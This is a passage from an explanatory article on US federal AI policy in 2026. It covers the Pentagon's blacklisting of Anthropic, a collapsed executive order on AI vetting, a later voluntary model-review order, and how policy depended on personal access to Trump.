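The administration's hands-off approach did not last. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. Two months later, the White House was working on ways for agencies to use Anthropic's new models anyway. It was also considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

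Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, with technology executives around him, but the plan collapsed a few hours beforehand. Axios (2026) reported that a top adviser and some of the executives had objected, and that Trump did not really want to regulate AI. In June, he signed an order under which the government's review of new models is voluntary.

Officials dealt with companies case by case. The administration imposed export controls by letter in its dispute with Anthropic. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, Axios reported. Without clear rules, companies had to deal with personalities and politics as much as with policy. By July, the government had given the go-ahead to the most powerful new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release.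 Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) said this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, and that some experts thought the government could have avoided the scramble.

The prediction that AI would "run wild" under Trump therefore held for about a year and a half. The newsletter's other forecast, that policy would depend on who had Trump's ear, has held up better. Rosenberg's description of the industry's influence was accurate for 2025 but needs updating. Sacks had left his post by late June 2026, when he publicly warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for beating China. Axios described a split between AI supporters who put national security first and those who put the AI race first. Still, the executives who helped stop the May order clearly had not lost their access.
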